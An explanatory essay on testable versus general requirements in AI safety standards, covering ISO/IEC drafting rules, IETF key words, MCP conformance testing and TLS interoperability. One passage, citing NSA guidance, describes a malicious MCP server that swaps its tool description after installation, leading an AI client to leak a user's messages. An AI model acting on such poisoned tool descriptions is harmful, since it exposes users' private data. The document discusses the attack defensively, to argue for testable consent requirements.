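# Testable and General Requirements in AI Safety Standards and Conformity Assessment

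## How a requirement becomes testable and how conformity is assessed

A safety standard is a published document that states what a product, process or organisation must fulfil to count as safe enough for some use. Each such statement is a requirement, and conformity assessment is the work of showing that the product, process or organisation fulfils it. Standards bodies and governments are now writing requirements for artificial intelligence, and they face a choice that long predates AI. They can word a requirement so that a test settles whether it has been met, or they can name an aim and leave the assessor to judge whether it has been met.

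An early draft of a ladder standard might say "a ladder shall be strong enough", and a later draft "a ladder shall carry 150 kg for one minute without permanent bending". The later wording lets a maker in one country and a laboratory in another load the same ladder and reach the same verdict, and the maker can find out the result before selling anything. Under the earlier wording they may well disagree, because the maker is thinking of somebody changing a light bulb and the laboratory is thinking of a roofer carrying a bag of tiles.

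A ladder can satisfy the 150 kg wording and still have welds that crack in frost or joints that work loose after a few thousand climbs. An assessor could refuse that ladder under the vague clause but has to pass it under the precise one.

A testable requirement is one for which a stated procedure lets competent assessors reach the same yes or no answer. A general requirement states an aim for many kinds of system and leaves open how to meet or measure it, as "strong enough" does for a ladder and "an appropriate level of robustness" does for an AI system. The conformance criterion is the condition used to decide whether a ladder meets the requirement. The later draft states this criterion and a pass/fail threshold of 150 kg, while the early draft leaves the assessor to supply a criterion.

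An assessment is reliable to the extent that repeated assessments of the same thing agree, and valid to the extent that passing shows the property that the requirement exists to secure. An assessment can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, assessors would agree almost perfectly on whether a ladder meets a requirement to be yellow, but passing would show nothing about its strength. Poor reliability, however, does limit validity. Suppose two assessors judge 100 ladders against "strong enough" and disagree on 20 of them. If there is a right answer for each ladder, one assessor is wrong on each of those 20, so at least 20 of their 200 verdicts, or 10 per cent, are mistaken. The error rate could be higher, since they may both be wrong on some of the 80 ladders where they agree.

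### Four kinds of requirement

Requirements come in roughly four kinds. The invented examples below illustrate each kind for a ladder and for an AI system.

| Kind | Ladder | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | The rails shall be aluminium, at least 3 mm thick. | The system shall log every request it receives. |
| Measured performance | The ladder shall carry 150 kg for one minute without permanent bending. | The system shall refuse at least 95 of the 100 harmful requests in a fixed set. |
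| Process | The maker shall inspect every batch of welds and keep the records for five years. | The developer shall hold a risk review before each release and keep the minutes. |
| Stated goal backed by an argument | The maker shall show, with evidence, that the ladder is safe for the loads its users will put on it. | The developer shall show, with evidence, that the system does not materially raise the risk of cyberattacks. |

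A prescribed design is the easiest requirement to check, since the assessor needs only a gauge, but it goes out of date fastest because it rules out alternatives that may be better, such as a carbon-fibre ladder. A measured performance requirement lets the maker use any material that holds the load. For a process requirement, the assessor checks the maker's records. These are only indirect evidence that the ladder is safe, because a maker can inspect every weld carefully and still be welding a bad design. With a stated goal, the maker writes an argument that the ladder is safe, which engineers call a safety case, and the assessor looks for flaws in it. Only this kind of requirement can cover failures that nobody thought of when drafting the standard, but the maker chooses the evidence and the verdict depends on how good the assessor is at finding flaws.

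Requirements of any of these kinds can be testable or general. The clause on weld records is testable, because the records are either there or missing. If it instead read "the maker shall have adequate inspection arrangements", it would still be a process requirement, but a general one. A standard can therefore consist entirely of testable requirements and contain no measurement of the product.

### The drafting rules of ISO and IEC

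The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of the world's technical standards. Their manual for committees, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, defines a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", from which nobody may deviate and still claim conformance (ISO/IEC, 2021). Committees may include only requirements that someone can verify, such as a ladder's ability to hold 150 kg. The manual specifically prohibits the phrases "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" as subjective. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, much as capitalised key words do in internet standards.

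The verifiability clause has not changed since at least the eighth edition of the ISO/IEC manual, from 2018. Slides from the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) show that the companion volume on procedure still cites the ninth edition, from 2021.

A standards committee cannot specify a product's stability, reliability (whether it keeps working) or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. If a committee wants ladder joints that last ten years, it needs something like a machine that treads on the rungs 50,000 times in a week, and some reason to think that this resembles ten years of use. Without such a test, the standard cannot include a lifetime requirement, even though lifetime still matters to the person on the ladder. Applied to AI, the same rule would exclude any property that shows only after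 months of use in changing surroundings, and several of the properties that worry people most may be of that kind.

ISO/IEC also say that committees should, wherever possible, express requirements as performance and avoid prescribing a design, because this leaves freedom for technical development. In the manual's example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would set stability and strength criteria under a stated load. ISO/IEC acknowledge that drafters can accidentally leave an important feature out of the performance criteria, and that testing performance can become "complicated, costly and lengthy".

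Standards should usually specify tests on the final product rather than requirements on the manufacturing process. ISO/IEC accept that pressure vessels are an exception, and that someone may have to inspect how they are made. They do not explain why, but presumably a hidden flaw may not show up in any test that leaves the vessel fit for sale. People who defend process requirements for AI are in effect arguing that AI systems are like pressure vessels in this respect. The strength of that argument depends on how much a test of the finished system can reveal.

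A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17007, gives guidance on writing documents that assessors can use. Its audience includes regulators and standards committees. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2009 edition in February. It keeps five principles, including that results from different assessors should be comparable. It sorts the contents of such documents into three categories: requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for a single activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole.

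The older edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009) gives the most practical drafting advice. It told writers to state requirements as results or outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where pertinent and the method for determining them, in enough detail for different parties to get comparable and reproducible results. ISO's 2016 booklet *Conformity assessment for standards writers* summarises what a test method should contain: how to choose and prepare the samples, what equipment to use, what data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and how much measurement uncertainty is tolerable.

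The ladder clause is still incomplete when checked against that list. It doesn't specify whether the 150 kg sits on the middle rung or the top one, or the angle at which the ladder leans. "Without permanent bending" is too vague to test until the committee sets a limit, say 1 mm. If the gauge is accurate to 0.2 mm, readings between 0.8 and 1.2 mm are in doubt, so the standard also has to state whether they count as a pass.

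The number of ladders tested also matters. Suppose 5 per cent of a large batch is defective and every defective ladder fails the test. If the laboratory tests three ladders, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so the bad batch usually passes. The laboratory has to test 59 ladders to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a test that samples an AI system's answers, so a pass on a handful of prompts is weak evidence against a fault that appears in one answer out of 20.

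The advice works best for things that can be put under load or measured. The 2009 edition's examples of well-stated outcomes include a security management system specified by the "effectiveness of the security environment and continual improvement". This example, which applies to an organisation, states an aim and sets no limiting value, so two auditors could disagree about whether a system meets it.

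ISO and IEC also use a looser definition of a requirement than the one in their drafting manual. The draft new edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, and notes that it can be "detailed or general". The stricter definition binds ISO and IEC committees, while the looser one covers whatever an assessor may have to deal with, including laws. Laws can use general terms such as "appropriate", and someone between the legislator and the assessor then has to supply the conformance criterion. In the EU, standards written at the European Commission's request can supply it, and firms that apply them can gain a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that those standards cover.

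### Who assesses, and what a certificate adds

ISO/IEC distinguish three parties that can apply the criterion. The provider can assess its own product, as when the operator of a facility declares that its waste stays below the limits for hazardous materials. A customer can assess it, as when a company audits its suppliers. An independent body with no stake in the product as seller or user can also assess it, as when a regulator requires certification before a product goes on the market.

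The Directives require committees to write requirements so that any of these parties could assess conformity, which ISO/IEC call the neutrality principle. For the same reason, the document containing the requirements should not specify who assesses conformity or what kind of mark the product will carry. Regulators and buyers decide that, and they can decide differently for the same ladder clause.

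A neutral requirement has to work even when the maker, who wants to pass, applies it. This is easy for the 150 kg clause, because a fixed load on a fixed rung leaves little room for a favorable interpretation, but hard for "strong enough". When a requirement is general, the result depends mostly on the assessor's competence and independence, so a law that combines general requirements with self-assessment relies heavily on the provider's good faith or on someone checking later.

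The load test is only one step in an assessment. In the scheme that ISO/IEC describe, the assessor first plans the work and selects samples. The next step, determination, establishes the facts by testing, inspecting, auditing or other means. A reviewer then considers whether the sampling and tests were suitable and adequate for showing that the product fulfils its requirements. Someone decides whether it does, and the body issues a statement of conformity only after that decision. The body may later repeat some of the work, which is called surveillance, to keep the statement valid. ISO/IEC distinguish a report that the sampled ladders passed from a statement of conformity, because the statement also gives assurance about how the assessors reached that result. People who say loosely that an AI system has "passed" an evaluation often leave out the review step.

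Certification is a statement of conformity from an independent body, and it often includes surveillance. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work, but does not test the product itself. Two accredited certifiers can each apply a general requirement consistently and still differ from each other if each has its own interpretation of "strong enough".

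A certifier can examine a product or an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and records. A buyer who sees only a logo may not know which one was certified. The Directives forbid committees to make a product's conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001. *Information technology* (2024), a draft guide to assessment schemes, allows a scheme to combine product certification for an AI system with management system certification for the organisation that uses it.

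### What precision costs

If testable requirements are so convenient, why does anyone write general ones? The standard economic answer comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. As Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out the matter, the difference lies in when a legal command gets its content. Lawmakers fill in a rule before people act. A "standard" in the lawyers' sense gets its content afterwards, when a judge or official decides a case. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. (The word is unlucky here, since a technical standard may contain either sort of command. For the purposes of this account, Kaplow's rules are testable requirements and Kaplow's standards are general ones.)

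A precise requirement takes more work to write, because someone has to work out the right answer for cases that have yet to arise. A vague one is harder to apply, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it means or pay for advice, and every assessor has to work out the answer again. Which kind is less burdensome overall therefore depends on how often people will use the requirement.

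With invented numbers, say that a committee needs 2 million to develop and validate a test procedure for ladders. Judging one ladder model against "strong enough" takes 50,000 in expert time, and running the test takes 30,000. Each assessment under the testable clause then saves 20,000. In general, if writing the procedure costs F, a judged assessment costs g and a tested one costs t, the procedure pays for itself once the number of assessments N exceeds

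F / (g − t) = 2,000,000 / 20,000 = 100.

The committee's work produces a net loss of 1.2 million if there are 40 assessments and a net saving of 18 million if there are 1,000. Makers who never undergo formal assessment also count, because they too have to work out what the clause requires. If 500 of them each save 2,000 on advice, that adds 1 million in savings and lowers the break-even point to 50 assessments.

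A test procedure may not recover its cost before it goes out of date. Suppose five AI developers each release four systems a year, so there are 20 assessments a year, with the same costs as in the ladder. The procedure takes five years to recover its 2 million cost, which is a long time for an AI test to stay current. If it goes out of date after two years, it will have saved only 800,000, for a net loss of 1.2 million. On cost, at least, a testable requirement is better suited to a product that changes slowly and has many makers, and a general one to a product that changes quickly and has few.

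Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, stresses that how precise a requirement is and when its content is fixed are separate questions. The 150 kg clause is crude partly because it is short. A committee could instead write a long schedule of loads by ladder type, temperature and age, all testable and fixed in advance. Some objections to testable requirements are therefore really objections to simple ones, which more detail would address, though adding it costs money. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also devotes a section to precedent. When officials publish their decisions and follow them, a vague command gradually acquires the content of a precise one, and the work done on early cases reduces the work needed on later ones. This requires published reasons, because other certifiers cannot build on reasoning that a private certifier keeps in its files.

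The break-even calculation leaves out wrong verdicts. Kaplow does discuss them, as overinclusion (a rule that catches harmless conduct) and underinclusion (a rule that lets harmful conduct through), but a cost comparison that counts only drafting and assessing can easily mislead. Suppose that a dangerous ladder model, once on sale, does 3 million in harm, and that the test lets through one more dangerous model per 100 assessments than careful judgement would. The extra expected harm is then 30,000 per assessment, which exceeds the 20,000 saved, so the test never breaks even. If the test lets through one more per 200, the extra harm is 15,000, the net saving is 5,000, and the break-even point moves from 100 assessments to 400. Judgement can also be less accurate than the test, because assessors get tired and some depend on the maker for their next contract. In that case the test may be better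 on both accuracy and cost.

Gaming is harder to include in the calculation because it changes the error rate. Suppose the committee chose a load on the middle rung because, among the ladders then on sale, the ones that held it were sound throughout. Once the clause is in force, makers learn where the load goes, and one of them strengthens the middle rung and saves metal on the others. Its ladders still pass and laboratories still agree on the results, so the test is as reliable as before, but it no longer has the validity that the committee measured. General requirements can be gamed too, by hiring someone better at arguing the maker's case or by looking for a lenient certifier. Laboratories can counter gaming by loading a rung chosen at random, buying their samples in shops, or testing again a year after the certificate, but each of these measures reduces the 20,000 that the test was saving.

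## Untestable requirements in internet protocol standards

ISO and IEC forbid their committees to write requirements that nobody can verify. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no such ban. Its standards contain many thousands of requirements marked by capitalized words such as MUST, and some of them cannot be tested. IETF engineers argue about these on public mailing lists, which provide a fairly good record of why people write untestable requirements and how they benefit from them.

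The IETF publishes its documents as numbered RFCs, short for "Request for Comments". Some RFCs are standards, and others are advice or experiments. A typical standard describes a protocol, meaning the messages that two programs exchange and what each program does on receiving them. If both programs follow it, one company's browser can fetch a page from another company's server software. IETF engineers call this interoperation, and it is their main goal for a standard.

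### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually called RFC 2119, defines capitalised words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. MUST marks "an absolute requirement of the specification". SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional, but a program without the option MUST be prepared to work with a program that has it, and vice versa.

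These definitions specify how strongly a requirement binds but not how to check whether a program complies, so an author can put MUST in front of almost anything.

Bradner did restrict the words in another way, by asking authors to use them sparingly and only where interoperation requires it or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm is retransmission, since a program that resends lost data too often can clog the network for others. Authors must not use the words to force a particular method on programmers when interoperation does not depend on it. If a rule exists so that two programs can work together, connecting them is at least a rough test of it. Harm is harder to test for, because it may fall on a third party or show up only during an attack. Bradner warned that the effects on security of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle".

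In 2017, Barry Leiba's RFC 8174 updated the definitions of key words such as "MUST" in RFC 2119, and the IETF now publishes the two documents together as BCP 14. Leiba clarified that the words carry their special meanings only in capitals, so a lowercase "must" is ordinary English. He also stated that a sentence can be normative, meaning binding on whoever claims to follow the standard, without any key word.

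### A unit test for every MUST

In June 2020 Phillip Hallam-Baker opened a thread on the mailing list for discussing the RFC series about giving specifications a table of conformance requirements. The proposal was that each MUST should have at least one unit test, a small automatic check of a single behaviour.

Bormann (2020), in *Table of conformance requirements*, doubted that anyone could write a unit test for a line in RFC 4120: "Principals MUST keep their secret keys secret." RFC 4120 describes Kerberos, a system that lets users and services, called principals, prove their identity to one another across a network. Each principal uses a secret key as proof. The rest of Kerberos depends on this requirement because anyone who gets the key can pose as its owner. To test it, someone would have to show that no copy of the key exists in places such as a stolen laptop, an old backup or a sticky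 note.

Bormann also pointed out that many requirements contain no key word. Authors often write them as statements of fact when describing how the protocol works, and he called extracting them "an art form". He once tried software that indexes every key word in a document, but never used the results because the index lacked so many of the actual requirements. A table built from the MUSTs would therefore include some untestable requirements and omit others that would be easy to test.

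Sparks (2020), in the same thread, reported having tried something close to the proposal for about 20 years. His script pulls the key-word sentences out of a specification and numbers them. It was most useful for spotting key words that were meaningless, duplicated or contradictory. He had also taken the lists to interoperability tests, mainly the SIPit, where makers of internet telephone software test their products against one another. The lists did not help anyone there decide what to test or build test suites. Before testers could check a sentence, they had to agree on when it applied, and that often came down to opinion. When it did, Sparks would press for a change to the specification to make differing interpretations less likely.

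Huitema (2020) illustrated the problem with an item that Sparks's script had extracted from a draft of QUIC, a protocol that carries a large share of web traffic. The script labelled the item MUST-3 and copied the sentence that there are "certain operations that an application MUST be able to perform" on QUIC's data streams, but it left out the list of operations that follows in the draft. As a result, MUST-3 did not specify which operations were required.

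Touch (2020) wrote that even full internet standards contain many requirements that cannot be tested, such as a MUST about users or deployments. He argued that a SHOULD or a MAY always tests as "true" because authors do not have to state objectively when an exception holds. He also mentioned that the key words offer no notation for nested requirements of the form "MUST do A or B, unless it does C".

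Larry Masinter (2020) disagreed, at least about full standards, the IETF's most mature documents. He thought they should have clear conformance requirements, and that the IETF needed a way to decide whether several programs had implemented every feature and could work together. Touch asked why, since the IETF "has no compliance authority anyway". Bormann explained that RFC 2026, an older procedural document, had required reports on every feature. More than eight years before the thread, RFC 6410 had replaced that requirement with a milder one, that a specification should contain no unused features that greatly complicate the software.

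Nobody in the thread counted how many MUSTs are untestable. The share in protocol documents may well be small, since most MUSTs there concern messages. The thread's evidence comes from people who write and test protocols for a living. Sparks's account deserves the most weight because he did the work and can report where it failed.

### Why a test cannot settle them

Bormann's Kerberos example binds people. Touch's requirements on deployments, meaning how an operator installs and runs the software, are similar. Even if the Kerberos code is flawless, the owner of a key can read it out over the telephone. The requirement to keep keys secret is still useful because it states the assumption on which the security of Kerberos rests, so people who cannot keep keys secret learn not to rely on it. Administrators also learn what to protect, and can write testable local rules, for instance that only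 one account may read the key file and that the key changes every 90 days, though a site can pass both rules after a thief has copied the key.

Requirements about a program's internal behavior are hard to test because outsiders see only its messages. Suppose a standard requires a server to erase each temporary key after use. A server that keeps the keys sends exactly the same messages as one that erases them, so the programs it communicates with can't tell whether it complies. Someone with the source code and a debugger might be able to check in an afternoon, so the requirement is untestable only from the outside. Programmers can still follow it when they write the code, and reviewers can look for it when they read the code. Sometimes a tester can also check an internal step indirectly. If a program must verify a signature before accepting a message, the tester can send a message with a forged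 signature. A refusal shows that the program caught that forgery, but not that it would catch a better one.

A tester cannot fail a program for ignoring a SHOULD, because the program may have a valid reason that the standard does not list. If 40 programs out of 100 ignore it, the tester can report the number but cannot call any one of the 40 a violation. Huitema (2025), in *Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, described SHOULD as "MUST UNLESS" with the reason generally missing. He also explained that the choice between MUST and SHOULD determines who has to fix a failure. If a program breaks a MUST, its partner may end the connection, and the program has to change. If a program ignores a SHOULD and its partner refuses to work with it, the partner is in the wrong and has to change. Similarly, a tester cannot fail a program for leaving out an option marked MAY, but under Bradner's condition the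 tester can send one message with the optional part and one without it, and fail a receiver that cannot handle both.

The problem with the QUIC sentence is much easier, since anyone who reads the next few lines can test it. Touch's nested requirement is also testable as written, and the errors come from copying only part of it. A program can do or not do each of A, B and C, which makes eight combinations, and "MUST do A or B, unless it does C" forbids only the one in which the program does none of them. A script that extracts "MUST do A" fails all four combinations without A, three of them wrongly.

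Standards also contain MUSTs that anyone could test but that their writers never expected programmers to obey. *Further Key Words for Use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Barnes, Kent and Rescorla, 2013), an informed joke published on 1 April 2013, proposed "MUST (BUT WE KNOW YOU WON'T)" for requirements that a document needs to get through formal review but that are too inconvenient to implement. Its example is a real MUST about login methods from the standard for the XMPP messaging protocol, which programmers would ignore because the software library they relied on lacked a necessary function. It also proposed "SHOULD CONSIDER" for authors who think that programs should do something but are "not sure quite what". Barnes, Kent and Rescorla remark that security requirements in IETF documents had traditionally mixed the official key words with phrases like these, and that the official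 ones work best when the threats are clear.

### Attempts at repair

In March 2025 the IETF's steering group, which approves its standards, issued a statement on key words such as MUST and SHOULD because their use had become "less crisp". IESG (2025) asked authors to give reasons with a SHOULD, since a bare "You SHOULD do X" is less valuable to a reader than one that also explains what happens otherwise and why that is worse. It also advised them not to choose SHOULD merely because they are reluctant to commit to a MUST. If a SHOULD is meant to tolerate older programs, the text should say so, and preferably add that no other reason is valid. This last piece of advice helps testers most, because they can then fail a new program that ignores the SHOULD but has no older programs to tolerate.

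In the same statement, the steering group accepted uses of the key words beyond Bradner's two purposes, including operational requirements such as mandatory logging and configuration. These requirements apply to deployments, which Touch had named among the untestable cases, so the steering group was making SHOULDs easier to judge while allowing more requirements that testing the software cannot check. It also reminded authors that a plain statement such as "The client sends a CR and LF after a command" (two characters that end a line) is binding without any key word. That requirement is testable, but a search for MUST would miss it. The RFC Editor, who prepares the documents for publication, does not have to catch misuse of the key words, so reviewers have to do it.

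In August 2025, IETF participants argued about this again, out of worry that operational documents were telling network operators they MUST do things that some of them had good reasons not to do. Huitema warned that if authors write MUST where good reasons for exceptions exist, programs that enforce the rule will refuse to work with those that cannot follow it. If authors are too lenient, he said, programs gradually diverge, as RFC 9413 describes. He advised authors to list the exceptions they know of. Where they cannot foresee the exceptions, he advised them to write SHOULD and explain what a program should do when the program it is communicating with does not comply.

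Bormann had meanwhile asked a language model to find SHOULDs without stated exceptions in RFC 8949, a data format specification he helped to write. It found some, but the whole paragraph containing one of them explained what would go wrong, in different words from the steering group's model sentence. This made him doubt that the IETF should prescribe a phrasing. Neither Huitema nor Carpenter (2025) saw a need to rewrite BCP 14. Carpenter thought it "as clear as it reasonably can be" and wanted everyone who handles a draft to look out for unexplained SHOULDs and over-zealous MUSTs. Huitema observed that reviewers already flag them quite often.

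In July 2025, Martin Thomson of Mozilla made a more drastic proposal in *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability* (Thomson, 2025). He argued that the IETF could use MUST alone, since the other key words are redundant or hide interoperability problems. Usage has already moved in that direction. Of 803 documents published after RFC 9000, 644 cite BCP 14. These use MUST 17,327 times, an average of about 27 times each, and its exact synonym SHALL 810 times. That is a ratio of about 21 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in a set of much older RFCs.

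Thomson's treatment of options and prohibitions would make standards easier to test. He credits Stuart Cheshire with the remark that a MAY for one program is a MUST for the others, and wants authors to state what the others must do. For prohibitions, he would often have authors specify how other programs react to the forbidden act, for example by ending the connection with an error. A tester can check "a receiver MUST end the connection on receiving X" by sending X, but can check "a sender MUST NOT send X" only by waiting to see whether X appears. This would not make the Kerberos requirement testable, because a receiver cannot tell whether a key has been stolen. The proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and was due to expire in January 2026.

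In February 2026 Éric Vyncke, reviewing a draft for HTTP (the protocol of the web), objected to a SHOULD because under the steering group's statement one "cannot appear alone". The statement only calls an unexplained SHOULD less valuable. Within a year a reviewer was applying this advice as a rule, which is roughly how Kaplow expects vague commands to harden when officials apply them in public. Thomson (2026) defended the usage as "unfortunate, but a consequence of the protocol environment", and said that HTTP has many such cases for the same reasons. He left the details to replies to other reviewers. One likely reason is that web traffic passes through many intermediate machines whose owners adopt new rules late or never, so a MUST would immediately put much of the existing web in breach.

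A standard can also be made more testable by removing its untestable requirements. In September 2020, a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, was preparing tests for a standard on decentralised identifiers. In *DID Core Conformance Statements*, Sporny (2020) asked the group's members for new wording for the non-testable statements, because the editors were about to start "modifying/dropping" statements to make the test suite easier to build. Rewording a requirement can improve it, as it did for Sparks, but dropping one only increases the proportion of the document that has a test. Removing the line about secret keys from the Kerberos standard, for example, would not make Kerberos any harder to break into with a stolen key.

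### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects applications built on language models to outside tools and data, uses the same key words. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. The host is the application that the user sees, a client is the connector inside it, and a server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a database or sending e-mail. The model can decide which tool to call. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), programmers download MCP's software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code for building clients and servers) more than 400 million times a month. The current version, the fifth, is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that there would be two releases a year from then on.

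The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have adopted something very close to the 2020 proposal. Their rule, SEP-2484, is listed as final in MCP's index of proposals. A proposal that changes behaviour visible to the other side of a connection cannot become final until somebody has added a test for it. The test must come with a file that has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal. Each row names the check that covers the requirement or gives a reason for leaving it out. A program that ignores a SHOULD gets a warning instead of a failure, which is a sensible way to address Touch's complaint. If a test and the text disagree, the text takes precedence.

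The rule was written because programmers were translating English prose into code, and later tests sometimes revealed that two "compliant" SDKs disagreed. Writing tests has also exposed ambiguities in the wording, as it did for Sparks.

The rule accommodates Bormann's objection by allowing exclusions. If a requirement governs "client rendering, implementation internals, or similar", its row needs only a reason instead of a test, and a proposal that contains nothing else needs no test at all. The rule treats ten MUSTs with eight exclusions as a warning sign that either the subject is hard to test or the test author stopped early. Exclusions affect the scores because the Model Context Protocol grading scheme counts only applicable tests. An SDK must pass 100 per cent of them for Tier 1, the highest grade, and 80 per cent for Tier 2. An SDK that passes the checks on the two remaining MUSTs therefore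 scores 100 per cent on that proposal, even though eight of its ten MUSTs are untested. The rule does not apply to older proposals, so whole areas of the protocol may have had no such accounting of their requirements.

Most of the safety requirements are the kind the rule lets authors exclude. The examples below all come from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current version.

| Requirement | Key word | Can the other side of the connection see whether a program complies? |
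|---|---|---|
| A server that marks a parameter for copying into a message header gives the header a name that is not empty. | MUST NOT be empty | Yes. The name is in the list of tools that the server sends. |
| A client that repeats a request with extra information gives it a new identifier. | MUST | Yes. Both messages carry their identifiers. |
| Servers: "Rate limit tool invocations" | MUST | Partly. A tester can flood the server with calls, but the page sets no rate. |
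| Servers: "Implement proper access controls" | MUST | Partly. A tester can try calls without permission, but "proper" has no definition. |
| Clients treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted, unless they trust the server. | MUST | No. The client does this internally. |
| Clients: "Prompt for user confirmation on sensitive operations" | SHOULD | No. The prompt appears on the user's screen. |

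ISO and IEC would strike out "proper access controls" for the same reason they would strike out "of adequate strength". MCP requires these controls with its strongest key word, MUST, but only recommends the control that most people would think of first. The page states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Just above this, it leaves developers free to choose any interface, since "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

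MCP's consent requirements are unclear, for example when a client runs a simple search tool without asking its user. Under the overview page in the June 2026 draft for the current version, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", so the client is in breach. Under the tools page, applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts "for operations", so the client has departed from a recommendation, possibly for a good reason. Further down the same page, clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, so the client has not departed from that recommendation if the search is not sensitive.

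The strictest of these sentences has its "must" in lowercase. The Model Context Protocol overview adopts BCP 14 with Leiba's clause that key words have their special meaning only in capitals, so this "must" is ordinary English. But Leiba also held that text can bind without key words, and a developer could therefore read the sentence as either a binding rule or a principle. Under SEP-2484, the file's rows are based on the capitalised key words, so a new proposal that phrased its consent rules this way could leave them out of the file without even listing them as exclusions.

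The overview acknowledges that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the same limit applies to a test that only watches messages. A tester who controls both the client and the server can do more. They can install the client, connect it to a server with a tool that deletes files, ask the model to delete something, and see whether a confirmation prompt appears. If they refuse, the call should never reach the server. A buyer or regulator could run this test on every client it cares about, and competent testers would mostly agree on the result. No such test can check the overview's requirement that users "understand all data access and operations", which, like the Kerberos line, applies to users as much as to the software.

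Even a working consent prompt may protect users less than it seems to. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance issued by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The client then leaked the user's messages without notice or approval. A client that had asked for consent at installation would have passed a test for a consent prompt and still leaked the messages. Requiring clients to ask again whenever a tool's description changes would block the switch. This requirement would be testable, since the tester runs the server and can change the description. The NSA called MCP's design "flexible and underspecified" and asked for clearer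 specifications and better validation tools.

Conformance tests can already check some hidden safety behaviour. In the talk *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton, one of MCP's core maintainers, describes simulating attacks on SDKs. The July changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a rule that suits this method well. When a login service returns a code to a client along with its own name, the client MUST compare that name with the service it had recorded before it uses the code. The comparison is internal, but a tester can send a code under the wrong name and see whether the client uses it.

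Many servers also seem to break the requirements that can be tested. *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a set of slides from Arcade, a company that works with MCP, reports a test of running servers against the specification's requirements. Six per cent passed every check, 9 per cent failed one, and 85 per cent failed two or more. Arcade has an interest in showing that servers need help, and it tested against versions of the specification from before July. But its program could only have checked what it could observe from outside, so vague wording is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The slides point to four revisions of the specification in 12 months, and to a public conformance suite that "nobody knows".

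## A rule in the TLS protocol that went untested

IETF engineers check whether programs that different people wrote from the same document work together, but the IETF does not certify software. Two teams each write a program without sharing code, then connect the two programs. If the connection works, the teams probably interpreted the parts of the document it used in the same way. If it fails, either one program has a bug or the text is ambiguous, and the engineers can fix the problem.

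RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 process document, made this a formal step. A specification began as a Proposed Standard. To advance it, its supporters had to submit a report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together, and widespread use could then make it a full standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), published as RFC 6410, merged the upper two levels. Under RFC 6410, an Internet Standard needs at least two independent interoperating implementations with widespread deployment, and it must have no known errors that would stop a new program from working with existing ones. RFC 6410 also dropped the formal report, on the grounds that deployment and use are enough to show that programs interoperate.

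Few specifications get that far. Housley and colleagues wrote that the vast majority stay at the first level, Proposed Standard. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), the draft meant to replace both documents, a specification usually needs neither an implementation nor operational experience to reach that level. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, was still a Proposed Standard when the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced a revised text in July, although browsers and servers from many makers use TLS 1.3 together every day. In practice, that everyday use serves as the test in place of the formal step.

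### What a working connection shows

A working connection is good evidence about behaviour that the other side can see, such as the order and format of messages and the replies to them. If one program sends a length in bytes and the other expects bits, somebody finds out within minutes, without a conformance criterion or an assessor.

An interoperability test, like any test that only observes messages, cannot check whether secrets are kept or consent is obtained, and it can favor an implementation that is less secure against attack. A web server proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser has to check. A browser that skips the check will connect to every honest server, including those with expired certificates, so it does slightly better in an interoperability test than a browser that follows the standard. It will also connect to an impostor, but interoperability tests don't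 include impostors.

Testing two programs by connecting them to each other also misses rules that neither program has a reason to use. The trouble arose this way, even though the TLS rule was easy to test.

### Servers that rejected the future

A TLS connection begins when the client (usually a browser) sends a message called the client hello. Until TLS 1.3, the hello contained the highest version number that the client supported, and the server replied with the newest version that both supported. These version numbers continue from SSL 3.0, the protocol TLS grew out of, so 3.1 means TLS 1.0 and 3.3 means TLS 1.2. Under the TLS 1.2 standard, a server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.2 and receives 3.8 MUST reply with 3.3 and continue the connection.

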